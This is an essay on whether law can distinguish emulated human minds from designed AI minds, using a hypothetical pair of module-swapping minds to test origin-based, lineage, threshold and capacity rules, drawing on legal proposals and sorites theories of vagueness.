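# Modified and hybrid minds: can the law keep emulated and designed minds apart?

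## Emulated minds, designed minds and legal rules based on origin

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. The copy, called an emulation, "upload" or "em", reproduces the working of that brain closely enough to behave as the brain would. Engineers build a designed mind, or train it by machine learning, without copying any particular brain. Some writers call this "de novo AI". Both kinds are digital minds because they run on computers, whether or not they feel anything.

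A country with both emulated and designed minds might rank emulations higher because they come from human beings. Officials would then have to tell the two apart, but the difference could shrink if emulations swapped copied parts for engineered ones or designed minds took in parts copied from human brains. This situation may never arise. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found meaningful progress only in small organisms such as worms, flies and young zebrafish.

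### Scan, model, run

The usual plan for emulating a brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before. The plan starts with a scan, which destroys the brain with present methods. Researchers fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that a human scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues would first record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because a wiring diagram alone is not enough to determine how the neurons behave.

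Next, to turn the images into a model, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then assign numerical settings to the neurons and connections and write rules for how their states change over time. To run the model, a computer applies those rules repeatedly, while a simulated or robotic body feeds in sights and sounds and turns the output into movement or speech.

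Builders would not need to understand the whole brain to emulate it. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a sufficiently complete list of its parts and local rules would be enough. The builders could end up with a working mind but little insight into how it produces intelligence, which would make the copy difficult to alter later.

An emulation must also match how the brain works, not only what it does. A brain in state x(t) at time t, receiving inputs I, changes state by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, *simulates* the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require in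 practice only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. So the model is a designed mind, or part of one, however much it sounds like the writer.

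Even a true emulation might lack what a lawmaker cares about. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success. At one level, the software resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. At a higher level, the emulation has the subjective experiences the original would have had. At another, it is correctly described as the same person or as that person's surviving continuation. Sandberg and Bostrom leave these higher levels largely unexamined and say it is not obvious how the levels relate. Engineers could therefore build an emulation correctly and still not know whether it is conscious or whether it is the person they scanned.

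### The origin rule

An *origin rule* is a legal rule that gives emulations a higher status than designed minds because emulations derive from a human being. *Status* means a being's standing in law, such as personhood or citizenship, rather than the particular property or contracts it holds. A person who sells a house keeps the same status, but would lose status if the law no longer allowed them to own one. Moral status is separate from legal status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, on which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. A company, for example, is a legal person, but few people think it can be wronged the way a child can.

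A law is an origin rule only if it treats minds differently because of their origin. A law that favoured emulations because they did better on a test of consciousness would not be an origin rule, even if every emulation passed and every designed mind failed.

There are three arguments for an origin rule. An emulation may continue the life of a person whom the law already recognises. Its values should be familiar, because it inherits human habits of mind. There is also better reason to believe it is conscious, because it copies the workings of a conscious system.

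The continuity reason depends on the top rung of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, which is a philosophical claim that no scan can confirm. The values reason has more support. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, assumes that an em has the same mental habits and styles as its human original. We can't presume the same of designed minds, because, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, biological minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds. But a mind with familiar values is not necessarily friendly, since an emulated tyrant would have them too. The forum post *3. Uploading* notes that uploads would not be aligned with humanity or with each other, since humans are not aligned with each other either.

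There is limited survey evidence for distinguishing emulated from designed minds on grounds of consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their median probability that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. One participant attributed the appeal of brain emulation to its similarity to structures already known to have mental life. The sample probably leaned towards people who take digital minds seriously, the brain simulations in question included those of animals, and the estimates concern whole categories rather than particular systems. Taken at face value, the results support somewhat more confidence in emulations, but an 18-point gap between two fairly high estimates is weak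 grounds for granting citizenship to one kind of mind and treating the other as equipment.

The same respondents thought the first conscious digital minds were much more likely to be machine-learning systems than brain simulations, with median estimates of 50% and 15% respectively. If they are right, legislators would be dealing with designed minds well before any emulation could ask for better treatment.

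### How the two kinds could mix

The mildest way to change an emulation is to edit its settings, which alters some numbers in the model but leaves its parts in place. An emulation might, for example, weaken the simulated chemistry behind its anxiety. Running on faster hardware does not count, since it changes only the mind's speed. In Hanson's scenario, nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of "tweaks", because brains are complex and poorly understood, though he allows for about a thousand useful ones.

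A further step is to replace *modules*, parts of a mind that each do one job, perhaps recognising faces, and could in principle be replaced separately. The replacement might do the same job with less computation, or do it better. Sandberg and Bostrom already allow an emulation to use different levels of detail in different places, so replacing a block of simulated neurons with an engineered substitute is a fairly small step from their design. But a human mind may not divide into modules. Their workshop judged that emulation would need to capture individual neurons firing, or finer detail, and those neurons may not form groups that each do one job.

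Further training differs from ordinary learning mainly in who plans it and how far it goes. Zanichelli and colleagues include full plasticity, with connections growing and disappearing, among the features of even a *minimal* brain emulation. Software frozen at the moment of the scan would not meet that standard, so a law could hardly make status depend on being unchanged since the scan.

An emulation could also merge with another mind, human-derived or designed. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, invent a case that combines merging with training. Their Emma starts from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and many of her settings are averages across those brains. She barely thinks at first, but reaches something like a dream state after the computing equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and thinks coherently after roughly another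 million years of trial and error. Bradley and Saad call her an emulation, and every part of her starting state came from human beings. But she copies no particular brain, so she falls outside the narrower definition of an emulation, and the continuity reason does not apply to her because there is no one person for her to continue.

Designed minds can also incorporate human material, much of it data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a team at Stanford plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the aim as a predictive model of the human brain. However well it predicts, such a model would not be a copy of any person, and functional MRI, one of the project's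 main methods, cannot resolve single neurons, as an emulation would require. If learning from human data were enough to give a mind human origin, every chatbot trained on human writing would qualify, and the origin rule would exclude almost no one.

A designed mind has a stronger claim to human origin if it takes in copied *parts*. If it installed a module from someone's emulation, it would contain a piece of that person's mental machinery, working as it did in them. It would then be a *hybrid mind*, one with both engineered parts and parts copied from a brain. An emulation that bought a single engineered module would also be a hybrid mind. The definition applies regardless of which kind of part came first, which creates a difficulty for a rule based on origin.

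### Mara and Ivo

Two hypothetical minds, Mara and Ivo, illustrate the difficulty. Each consists of 1,000 modules, and no one knows how to build either. Mara is an emulation of a human being, and each month she replaces one of her modules with an engineered part. Ivo is a designed mind, and each month he replaces one of his modules with a copy of one of Mara's original modules.

Suppose that Mara works upwards from module 1 and Ivo works downwards from module 1,000, and that Ivo's engineered parts are of the same designs that Mara buys. After 500 months, or a little under 42 years, the two are built alike, with engineered modules in positions 1 to 500 and modules of Mara's in positions 501 to 1,000. Both have been learning all that time, so the strictest form of the case also assumes that their learned contents match, including their memories. An engineer who examined them would then find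 no difference between them, although their histories differ.

The result depends on the order of replacement. If Ivo had also started from module 1, he would have reached month 500 with copies of exactly the modules that Mara had thrown away. He and Mara would each still be half human-derived, but they would have no modules in common.

### Three versions of the rule

Under a *threshold* version, a mind has the higher status as long as enough of the original remains. Researchers already use a cut-off like this to define their terms. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. A legislature might choose half, so that a mind needs at least 500 modules from a human original. Under a *lineage* version, a mind that was once an emulation keeps the higher status however it later changes itself. A mind's lineage is the chain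 of copies and changes that links it to its source, and its provenance is the evidence for that chain.

| Month | Mara's original modules | Ivo's copies of them | Status under a threshold of 500 | Status under lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Mara | Mara |
| 250 | 750 | 250 | Mara | Mara |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | both | Mara |
| 501 | 499 | 501 | Ivo | Mara |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Ivo | Mara |

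Changing the threshold would change the dates, but Mara would still lose her status and Ivo would still gain his. If the law required 700 human-derived modules, Mara would lose her status in month 301 and Ivo would gain his in month 700, and neither would hold it in between. If it required 300, both would hold it from month 300 to month 700.

The table is also based on the assumption that Ivo's copies count. A legislature could refuse to count them because they were added to his mind and are not what remains of an original. But then the law would treat Mara and Ivo differently at month 500 only because of their histories, and the threshold test would depend on lineage.

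A lineage rule also leaves a case unsettled in the table's last row. By month 1,000, Mara has none of the modules she began with, while Ivo consists entirely of copies of them. If someone had copied all of Mara in an afternoon, most people would call the result an emulation with a human lineage. Ivo has received the same 1,000 modules over 83 years. Anyone drafting a lineage rule would have to explain why gradual copying doesn't count, or accept that Ivo has a human lineage too.

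The *present-features* version replaces the origin rule with one that assigns status by what a mind is like now. Its best-known defence is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. They compare the opposite view to older beliefs that a person's worth depends on bloodline or caste, and note that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same moral status as any other child. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* states much the same principle.

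Under this principle, origin can still matter through its effects. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a procedure during pregnancy that leaves a child without a brain. The procedure affects the child's moral status only because the child then has no mind, and a child in the same condition from natural causes would have the same status. Origin can also serve as evidence. When nobody can inspect a mind properly, knowing that it came from a brain scan is a reason to think it conscious. Once Mara and Ivo are known to be built alike, that reason applies equally to both, as does the one about familiar values.

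Continuity is harder to dismiss. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. A defender of lineage can accept this and reply that history is the relevant difference, much as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. Mara made promises and raised children, while Ivo at most remembers doing so. That reply supports treating Mara as the one bound by her promises, but it is much less clear why it should make her a legal person and leave Ivo without any legal standing.

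## Legal proposals for emulations and designed minds

Legal writers on digital minds have mostly asked what such a mind can do or whether recognising it would benefit everyone else, and few have asked where it came from. The proposal closest to a rule based on origin is by Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and biotechnology executive, whose blog essay *What if the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) describes how a government might certify a digital copy of a person.

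### Certifying a copy

Rothblatt's copies are made by software called "mindware", which builds a mind from a "mindfile", a collection of digital records about a person. If the mind shares the person's identity, it is a *mindclone*. Any other digital mind with human-level consciousness is a *beman*, whether it is a failed copy or its makers never meant to copy anyone.

A mindclone is not strictly an emulation, because making one doesn't involve scanning a brain. In a later essay, *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011), Rothblatt imagines software that analyzes recordings of a person to infer what they tend to remember and forget. This is much closer to training a language model on a diary than to scanning a brain. Still, her legal scheme could cover emulations with a few changes to its technical standards.

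Every new mind gets a birth certificate as a beman. To become a legal mindclone, it must bring a government records office three proofs:

1. Its biological original swears that the two share an identity, because for at least a year the copy has shown the same personality, recollections, beliefs and values. The original also accepts that any reward or penalty for the copy falls on the original too.
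2. Technical evidence shows that the mindfile was large enough, and the mindware good enough, to meet official standards. Rothblatt compares this to the way governments certify drugs as safe and effective.
3. One or more psychologists certify the match, after seeing both for perhaps an hour a week over at least a year. Rothblatt thinks an office "may well" ask for this.

A beman that fails remains its creator's responsibility, and abandoning or neglecting it is as criminal as doing so to a child. It can still become a legal adult if it came from certified software and up to three psychologists find it equivalent to an adult human. Even a mind made with uncertified software could qualify if a panel of experts agreed that it valued human rights. Either kind of mind can therefore gain full rights, and human origin mainly affects whose identity it has and who is responsible for it until then.

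If Mara's original died in the scan, nobody could make the sworn statement, and Mara would have to apply as a beman. If a gentler scan left the original alive and Mara qualified after a year, her monthly replacements would not matter in themselves, because the examiners look at her memories and character rather than her parts. Rothblatt's 2011 essay also allows considerable drift. It requires only a preponderance of shared memories, emotions and habits of thought, and compares the gap between copy and original to the gap between a person at 20 and at 30.

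Ivo would start as a beman. By month 1,000, after about 83 years, he consists entirely of copies of Mara's modules. He might then ask the original Mara to swear for him, if she were still alive. But the technical evidence concerns how a mind was first made, and Ivo's makers built him from scratch. Rothblatt has no rule for a mind that gradually becomes a copy.

### Mindclones that diverge

Rothblatt considers a certified mindclone that later stops resembling its original, a change she likens to mental illness. She would let the original commit it to a "software hospital" for repair or, in the worst cases, terminate it painlessly. She reasons that ending a beman's life would be murder but terminating the mindclone would not, because the mindclone is part of the original's identity and that identity survives.

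She admits that this "seems ironic", since the law would protect a poor copy better than a faithful one. She answers that societies already treat harm to oneself more leniently than harm to others. Survivors of suicide attempts rarely face prosecution, for example, while someone who tries to suffocate a twin brother goes to prison.

The comparison doesn't work for a mindclone that has diverged from its original, because the two no longer share the identity that justified letting the original end it. By Rothblatt's own definitions, the mindclone ought to be a beman, and killing it ought to be murder. She could fix this by requiring a new examination before any termination, but she doesn't propose one. She also writes that the mindclone has the same power over the original, which, taken literally, would let it end the life of the human it came from.

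At month 500, Mara and Ivo are built alike, but the law may protect Ivo better. If he has qualified as an adult beman, anyone who deletes him commits murder. Mara benefits considerably from having her original's legal identity, but her original may have her deleted if she has changed too much.

An earlier proposal by Rothblatt (2009) would avoid this. In a talk on the citizenship of artificial persons, she suggested treating them like immigrants, letting them live, work and save immediately and become citizens after a real-life test. She noted that registrars already change the parents or the sex on a birth certificate when a judge orders it. A judge could also order a birth certificate for an artificial mind, with both parents listed as unknown, and in her view that mind would be a natural-born American citizen. Mara and Ivo could both use this route without anyone looking into their histories.

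### Artificial brain parts and human percentages

Kamil Muzyka's *The Right to be Uploaded* (2013) starts its case for emulations from medicine and considers three kinds of legal status for an uploaded entity, or "ent". The law could treat the ent as property, or perhaps as something like human remains, which relatives may keep but not desecrate. It could give the ent some human rights without personhood, much as it protects livestock. Or it could recognise the ent as a human person. Muzyka reports that lawyers who think about emulation usually prefer rights without personhood, because they hold that a person needs a body and human parents. That is also an origin rule, but it excludes Mara as well as Ivo.

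Muzyka argues for full personhood on the grounds that people don't stop being persons when they receive artificial parts. A patient with a prosthetic arm is still a person, and so is one with a device in place of damaged brain tissue. He thinks the amount replaced makes no difference, so a wholly artificial brain can still contain a human being. He mentions the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, but says it doesn't really concern the law.

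This is a good argument for the lineage version of the rule, and if it works, Mara is still a person in month 1,000. It does not apply to Ivo, who was artificial from the start. But it extends the medical cases a long way. Patients with brain implants keep most of their own brains, so doctors and courts can agree that they are persons without deciding whether they still would be if none of the brain remained.

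Muzyka also suggests three arrangements for a copy whose original is still alive. First, the family could store the copy until the original dies. Second, the original could supervise the copy for three to five years, as if it were an adolescent, before it became a separate adult. One problem he notes is that a copy of a five-year-old could come of age while the original was ten. Third, the law could treat the copy from the start as an adult descendant, with the same surname but without the original's copyrights or company board seats. Ivo in month 1,000 would fit this last arrangement rather well, because he could claim descent from Mara without claiming to be her.

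A lawmaker who distrusts lineage could count human parts instead, but *Endowed by Their Creator?* (Boyle, 2011) draws on genetics to show why that is risky. James Boyle, a law professor, imagines Vanna, a genetically engineered sex doll with a human appearance, a roundworm's rudimentary nervous activity and no brainstem. Her maker argues that she isn't human because her genome overlaps with ours by only 70%, less than a pumpkin's 75%. Boyle replies that such percentages are misleading, because a tiny genetic difference can have an enormous effect and nobody can say which similarities count without first deciding what makes a being a person.

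Mara's modules raise the same problem, because the 500 she keeps might include everything that lets her make plans and care about people, or they might mostly handle balance and eyesight. More (2008), a lecture by the philosopher Max More on the legal status of uploads and AIs, offers a way to weight them. A trait is more central to someone's identity if many other traits depend on it, if it is hard to change, if it has large social effects, or if the person says it matters to them. A taste for vanilla coffee would usually count for little. Weighting modules this way is better than counting them, but Mara would have a strong incentive to say that the ones she replaced had never mattered much to her.

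Boyle's notes mention three earlier suggestions for creatures that mix human and animal material, and each can be adapted to minds by putting modules in place of tissue or genes:

- D. Scott Bennett would require both higher cognitive ability and a "significant percentage" of human tissue. This is the threshold version with a mental test added, so Mara would still lose her status as Ivo gained his.
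- Rachel Fishman would accept either higher intellectual functions or human genetics. Mara and Ivo would both qualify throughout if both could think well enough, and their human parts would then make no difference.
- Ryan Hagglund proposed a sliding scale, on which a creature that looks more human needs fewer mental faculties. For software, looking human may take no more than a choice of avatar.

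### Tests of capacity

Another law professor, F. Patrick Hubbard, would mostly ignore a mind's origins. He argues in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) that an artificial entity should own itself, rather than be someone's property, if it has three capacities. It must be able to interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, have a sense of itself and care about carrying out a plan for its life, and be able to live in a community with others, at least on the basis of mutual self-interest. He allows exceptions for very good reasons and largely leaves aside voting and other political rights.

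Hubbard sorts the candidates for personhood into corporations, modified humans, modified animals and machines, and puts digital copies of people under modified humans. He applies the same test to every category. He expects even radically altered humans to pass, although ordinary humans might be tempted to deny them personhood because they fear the competition. He mostly asks questions about digital copies. Would people see the copy as the person, or as a machine running a simulation? Could it demand support from its original, as a child can from a parent? What should happen to a copy that a technical failure has left with a mental age of ten?

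Mara would pass Hubbard's test at the start if she worked as intended, and would keep passing as long as her new modules preserved the three capacities. Ivo would pass once he acquired those capacities, possibly before he installed any of Mara's parts. At month 500 they would get the same result.

But human beings don't have to pass a capacity test. Boyle points out that people in comas are legal persons although they lack most of the abilities that supposedly set humans apart from animals. A badly damaged emulation might claim the same exemption, but an equally limited designed mind could not. The law could therefore combine a capacity test with a weak origin rule, presuming that emulations are persons and requiring designed minds to prove that they qualify. This rule, which Hubbard doesn't propose, would harm Ivo less than a flat exclusion because he could still qualify, but it would bring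 back the problem of deciding whether Mara still counts as an emulation.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle about origin also counts against favouring Mara, but only while she and Ivo are alike in function and conscious experience, as in the strictest version of month 500. In month 250 they have different parts and may have different experiences, so they could still have equal status, but the principle alone doesn't establish it. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* gives a separate rule about substrate, under which it makes no moral difference by itself whether a mind runs on silicon or in living tissue. Mara can use the substrate rule to claim equality with biological humans, but Ivo needs the principle about origin to claim equality with Mara, because she runs on the same sort of hardware as he does.

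Minds with equal moral status could still be subject to different laws. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, caution that human norms may not always suit digital minds. For instance, one vote per person is a poor rule if a voter can make a thousand copies of herself before an election. This objection applies to both emulations and designed minds.

### Persons, objects and statuses in between

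A legal status between property and full personhood might seem to suit hybrid minds. Boyle thinks American courts could invent one, since they gave corporations some constitutional rights without clearly explaining why. He imagines a category that would be to full personhood what civil unions are to marriage, and he expects many people to find it just as unsatisfactory.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, think such arrangements are likely to fail. In their view, lawmakers can treat an AI system as an object, like a car or a dog. They can create a fictional person connected with the system, like a company, and abolish that person later. Or they can recognise the system itself as a non-fictional person, like a human being, with basic rights that don't depend on public convenience. A fictional person can't be upgraded into a non-fictional one,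 because their rights come from different sources. The authors' main example of the danger of mixing these categories is slavery, under which the law treated people as persons in some respects and objects in others. The authors would keep current AI systems as objects, but tentatively favour recognising some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities as non-fictional persons.

None of the three options that Alexander and colleagues offer is specifically for emulations. Mara and Ivo could both be non-fictional persons, though, because Alexander and colleagues count a person as "natural" if it exists independently of legal convention, even if someone manufactured it. Their account also makes the threshold rule look very harsh. Mara would turn from a person into an object in month 501 because she had replaced one more module, whereas under international law a state can hardly ever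 strip a human being of legal identity. If she kept her status, it would be because recognition is meant to last, and Ivo would keep the same status for the same reason.

The example of slavery is a strong argument against treating someone as half a person, but a weaker one against giving different persons different powers. Children can't vote or sign most contracts, yet they are not regarded as partly objects. Rothblatt's young bemans would be in a similar position.

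Simon Chesterman would not make AI systems persons at all for now. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, worries that companies would use artificial persons with no assets to escape paying for the harm they cause. He doesn't discuss emulations, and his four options for the future treat them in quite different ways:

- States could reserve legal personality for natural persons and their institutions, much as Utah has legislated that AI systems are not persons. Chesterman says natural persons have their status simply because they are human, so Mara's case would depend on whether she is human, which is the point in dispute.
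- They could make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines. A successful emulation is presumably self-aware, so Mara might be contraband too.
- They could let AI systems act for humans in limited fields such as trading, but never in their own name. If this covered emulations, Mara would have to act in someone else's name.
- They could agree an international charter to keep national rules consistent. That would stop Mara from gaining or losing her status at a border, but the signatories would still have to choose a rule.

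Some lawyers would define the human side more narrowly. When Boyle presented a draft of his argument to a group of jurists, several wanted to reserve constitutional personhood for living, breathing human beings born of a man and a woman. That would exclude Mara from the day of her scan. It would also exclude a human clone, and these jurists hesitated somewhat when someone pointed this out.

Chesterman would reconsider if a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. These are features of a mind as it is now, and either an emulated or a designed mind might have them. His worry about unpaid damages also applies to emulations, since a person could run up debts through a copy and then disown it. Rothblatt's sworn statement handles this problem better than most later proposals because it requires the original to accept the copy's penalties.

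### Minds with backups

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes minds by whether they can be copied. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay on physics and free will, he opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He concludes that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, but that deleting a copy that can be restored from others is at worst like property damage.

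Biological brains, unlike digital minds, may be impossible to copy exactly. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. If neurons and synapses hold everything that matters about a person, the theorem is irrelevant, because ordinary digital information can be copied. But if a person's identity depends on molecular detail, an upload could be a very good imitation and still not be that person. Aaronson treats this as an open scientific question. In the 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson proposed teaching AIs to protect and defer to minds that nobody can copy or back up, because those minds get only one chance.

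This puts Mara and Ivo on the same side of the line in every month, with biological humans on the other. Mara's human origin doesn't change this, since she became copyable when she became software. If molecular detail does matter, she may never have continued her original's life, in which case the argument from continuity fails. Installing a source of quantum randomness wouldn't move her across the line either. Aaronson says he would not value a digital AI that took some of its input from a "quantum-scale lava lamp", because it would behave much the same with the lamp unplugged.

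In the strictest version of month 500, Mara and Ivo are in effect backups of each other, so under Aaronson's rule about backups, deleting either would be something like property damage. A month later they differ in two modules. Aaronson thinks destroying something is worse the harder it is to replace, which makes the wrong a matter of degree, but a prosecutor would still have to decide whether a difference of two modules was enough for a murder charge.

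## Why small changes defeat a precise boundary

A difference of two modules seems too small to turn property damage into murder, and a difference of one seems too small to change anyone's legal status. But 1,000 one-module differences separate Mara in month 0 from Mara in month 1,000. A *sorites argument*, named after the Greek word for a heap, reaches an unacceptable conclusion through many harmless small steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit the first version to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The heap argument concludes that a million grains of wheat don't make a heap, because one grain doesn't make a heap and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap.

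### The argument in both directions

For Mara, the argument has two premises:

1. In month 0, when all her modules are original, Mara has the legal status of an emulation.
2. If she has that status in one month, replacing a single module doesn't remove it, so she still has it the next month.

It follows that she has the status in month 1,000, when none of her original modules remain. The second premise is shorthand for 1,000 separate claims, beginning with "if she has it in month 0, she has it in month 1". Each claim looks reasonable, and the logic that joins them is very simple.

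The same reasoning works against Ivo. In month 0 he has no human-derived modules and lacks the status. Installing one copied module never confers the status, so he still lacks it in month 1,000, when he consists entirely of copies of Mara's modules.

These conclusions conflict because Mara and Ivo pass through the same designs in opposite orders. Mara in month 700 and Ivo in month 300 both have engineered modules in positions 1 to 700 and Mara's modules in positions 701 to 1,000. A mind with that design has the status if we start from Mara but not if we start from Ivo. The same is true of all 1,001 designs, including the one Mara had on the day of her scan.

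A defender of the lineage version can accept both conclusions, since Mara and Ivo never share a history. But lineage has its own sorites problem, about the speed of copying. If copying all of Mara in an afternoon makes an emulation, taking one more day hardly seems to matter. After about 30,000 added days, the copying takes as long as Ivo's did.

A legislature can block the argument by setting a cutoff. If the law requires 500 human-derived modules, the second premise is false for the step from month 500 to month 501, and the law can say so without contradiction. But it is hard to justify choosing that month over its neighbours, because Mara's memories and values need not change noticeably when she crosses the line. To avoid picking a number, the legislature might say that a mind keeps its status while it is "substantially" an emulation. Judges would then have to apply a vague word to Mara's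 middle months, and philosophers disagree about how vague words work.

### Three theories for a judge

On Timothy Williamson's theory, a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one of the 1,000 claims about Mara is false, but we can't find out which. Wright (2021), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, models this view with 100 soldiers lined up by height, from 6 feet 6 inches down to 5 feet 6. An observer must judge by eye whether each is at least 5 feet 10. If the heights are evenly spaced, the 68th soldier is the first who is too short, but he is only about an eighth of an inch shorter than the man before him, so the observer can't pick him out.

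A tape measure would settle the question about the soldiers, but Williamson thinks we have no comparable way to find the boundary of a vague word. On his view, the boundary is fixed by how people are disposed to use the word, but nobody could survey all those dispositions or work out how they fix it. If he is right, Mara's case in month 480 already has a correct answer, but a judge who reached it might only have been lucky. The burden of proof would then decide many cases. Mara would lose if she had to show that she was still an emulation, and win if the state had to show that she wasn't. It is also hard to see what would fix the boundary here, since nobody has yet had to classify a half-replaced mind.

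Kit Fine's theory, *supervaluationism*, locates the problem in the meaning of the word. A vague word can acceptably be made precise in several ways, and a statement using it is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose a court could acceptably set the minimum anywhere from 300 to 700 human-derived modules. Then "Mara is an emulation" is true up to month 300, when she has 700 original modules, and false from month 701, when she has 299. In between it is neither true nor false, so a judge would have to make law rather than apply it. But after granting status to a mind with 450 original modules, the judge could not refuse it to an otherwise identical mind with 460.

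On this theory, it is true that there is a last month in which Mara has the status, because there is one wherever we draw the line. But we cannot truly say of any particular month that it is the last. Supervaluationists accept this odd result in order to keep most of ordinary logic.

A third group of theories allows degrees of truth. "Mara is an emulation" might be completely true in month 0, true to degree 0.5 in month 500 and completely false in month 1,000. Under a standard rule, an "if–then" claim falls short of full truth by the amount of truth lost from its first half to its second. Each of the 1,000 claims is therefore true to degree 0.999, which explains why they are tempting, but the shortfalls add up to a false conclusion.

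That diagnoses the problem well but doesn't help a court much. If someone deletes Mara in month 500, a jury can't convict them of murder to degree 0.5. The judge would need a rule about what degree of truth is enough, and any such rule is another cut-off. The numbers also need a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. Two emulations that have changed in different ways could be just as hard to rank.

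### A band of borderline cases

If lawmakers replaced the single line with a band, they would have two sharp lines instead of one. Suppose minds with at least 700 human-derived modules kept their status automatically, minds with fewer than 300 lost it, and a tribunal heard the cases in between. Mara would go from secure status to a tribunal in month 301 because of one module, and from a tribunal to no status in month 701 because of another.

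The legislature can't leave the edges of the band vague either, because the same problem recurs there. The term "borderline case" itself has borderline cases, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adding a zone for those would only create more edges. Supervaluationism has the same problem, because someone must explain why a minimum of 300 modules is acceptable and a minimum of 299 isn't.

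A band does make each step less harmful, because having to attend a hearing is much better than being reclassified from a person to equipment overnight. That is a practical reason to have a band, but it doesn't weaken the sorites argument.

### Lines that are reasonable and lines that hold

None of this predicts what courts and legislatures will do. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, reports wide agreement that sorites-style slippery slope arguments are invalid. A practical slippery slope is a forecast that allowing one thing will lead people to allow something worse. That forecast can come true even if the sorites argument is invalid, provided enough people see neighbouring cases as alike.

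Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguished objections to what is at the bottom of a slope from objections to its being a slope at all. Someone who fears that wholly engineered minds will end up with the vote is making the first kind of objection, and someone who complains that 500 modules is no better a limit than 499 is making the second. Williams also distinguished a reasonable line from one that will hold in practice. A limit of 500 is fairly reasonable, because it protects minds that are still at least half original. It might not hold, though, since Mara will have the same friends and the same job in month 501, and few officials would want to tell her that she is now property. A ban on all engineered modules might be easier to enforce but much less reasonable, because an emulation would lose its status for repairing a single fault.

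In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) argues that the useful question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line in a given place, not whether someone could. He describes several ways one decision can make the next more likely.

One mechanism works through voters' dislike of unequal treatment. Suppose the law begins by denying status to any emulation with an engineered module. A narrow reform would exempt emulations that had replaced a faulty module, and a wider one would also exempt those that had swapped a working module for a better one. In Volokh's own example, about school vouchers, 30% of voters like the halfway position least. With his percentages, the wider reform would get only 50% of the vote if proposed at the start. The narrow reform would get 60%, and once it was in force the wider one would get 60%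 too, partly from people who had wanted no reform but thought the halfway rule unfair. An origin rule could itself be such a halfway position, between giving status to no digital minds and giving it to all of them. Whether it would be unstable depends on how many voters think this way, which nobody knows yet.

A rule can also be abandoned because it is too hard to apply. Volokh recalls that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so difficult to administer. A limit on engineered modules could be abandoned for the same reason if inspectors couldn't count the modules easily.

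Laws can also change attitudes, because people often treat a law as evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Volokh expects this where the subject is complicated and many people have no strong opinion. Edited emulations would certainly be complicated, but people may well have strong opinions about what counts as human. Experimental work by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, which Jefferson describes, gives some support for a related effect. Participants decided whether a region deserved protected status for its natural beauty, based on the number of wild animal species living there. Many who had said no changed their minds when they learned that a region with a similar number had received the status. The researchers accepted that moral decisions are different because they rarely involve a number. A law that counted modules would supply one, so the result may apply better to Mara than to most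 moral questions.

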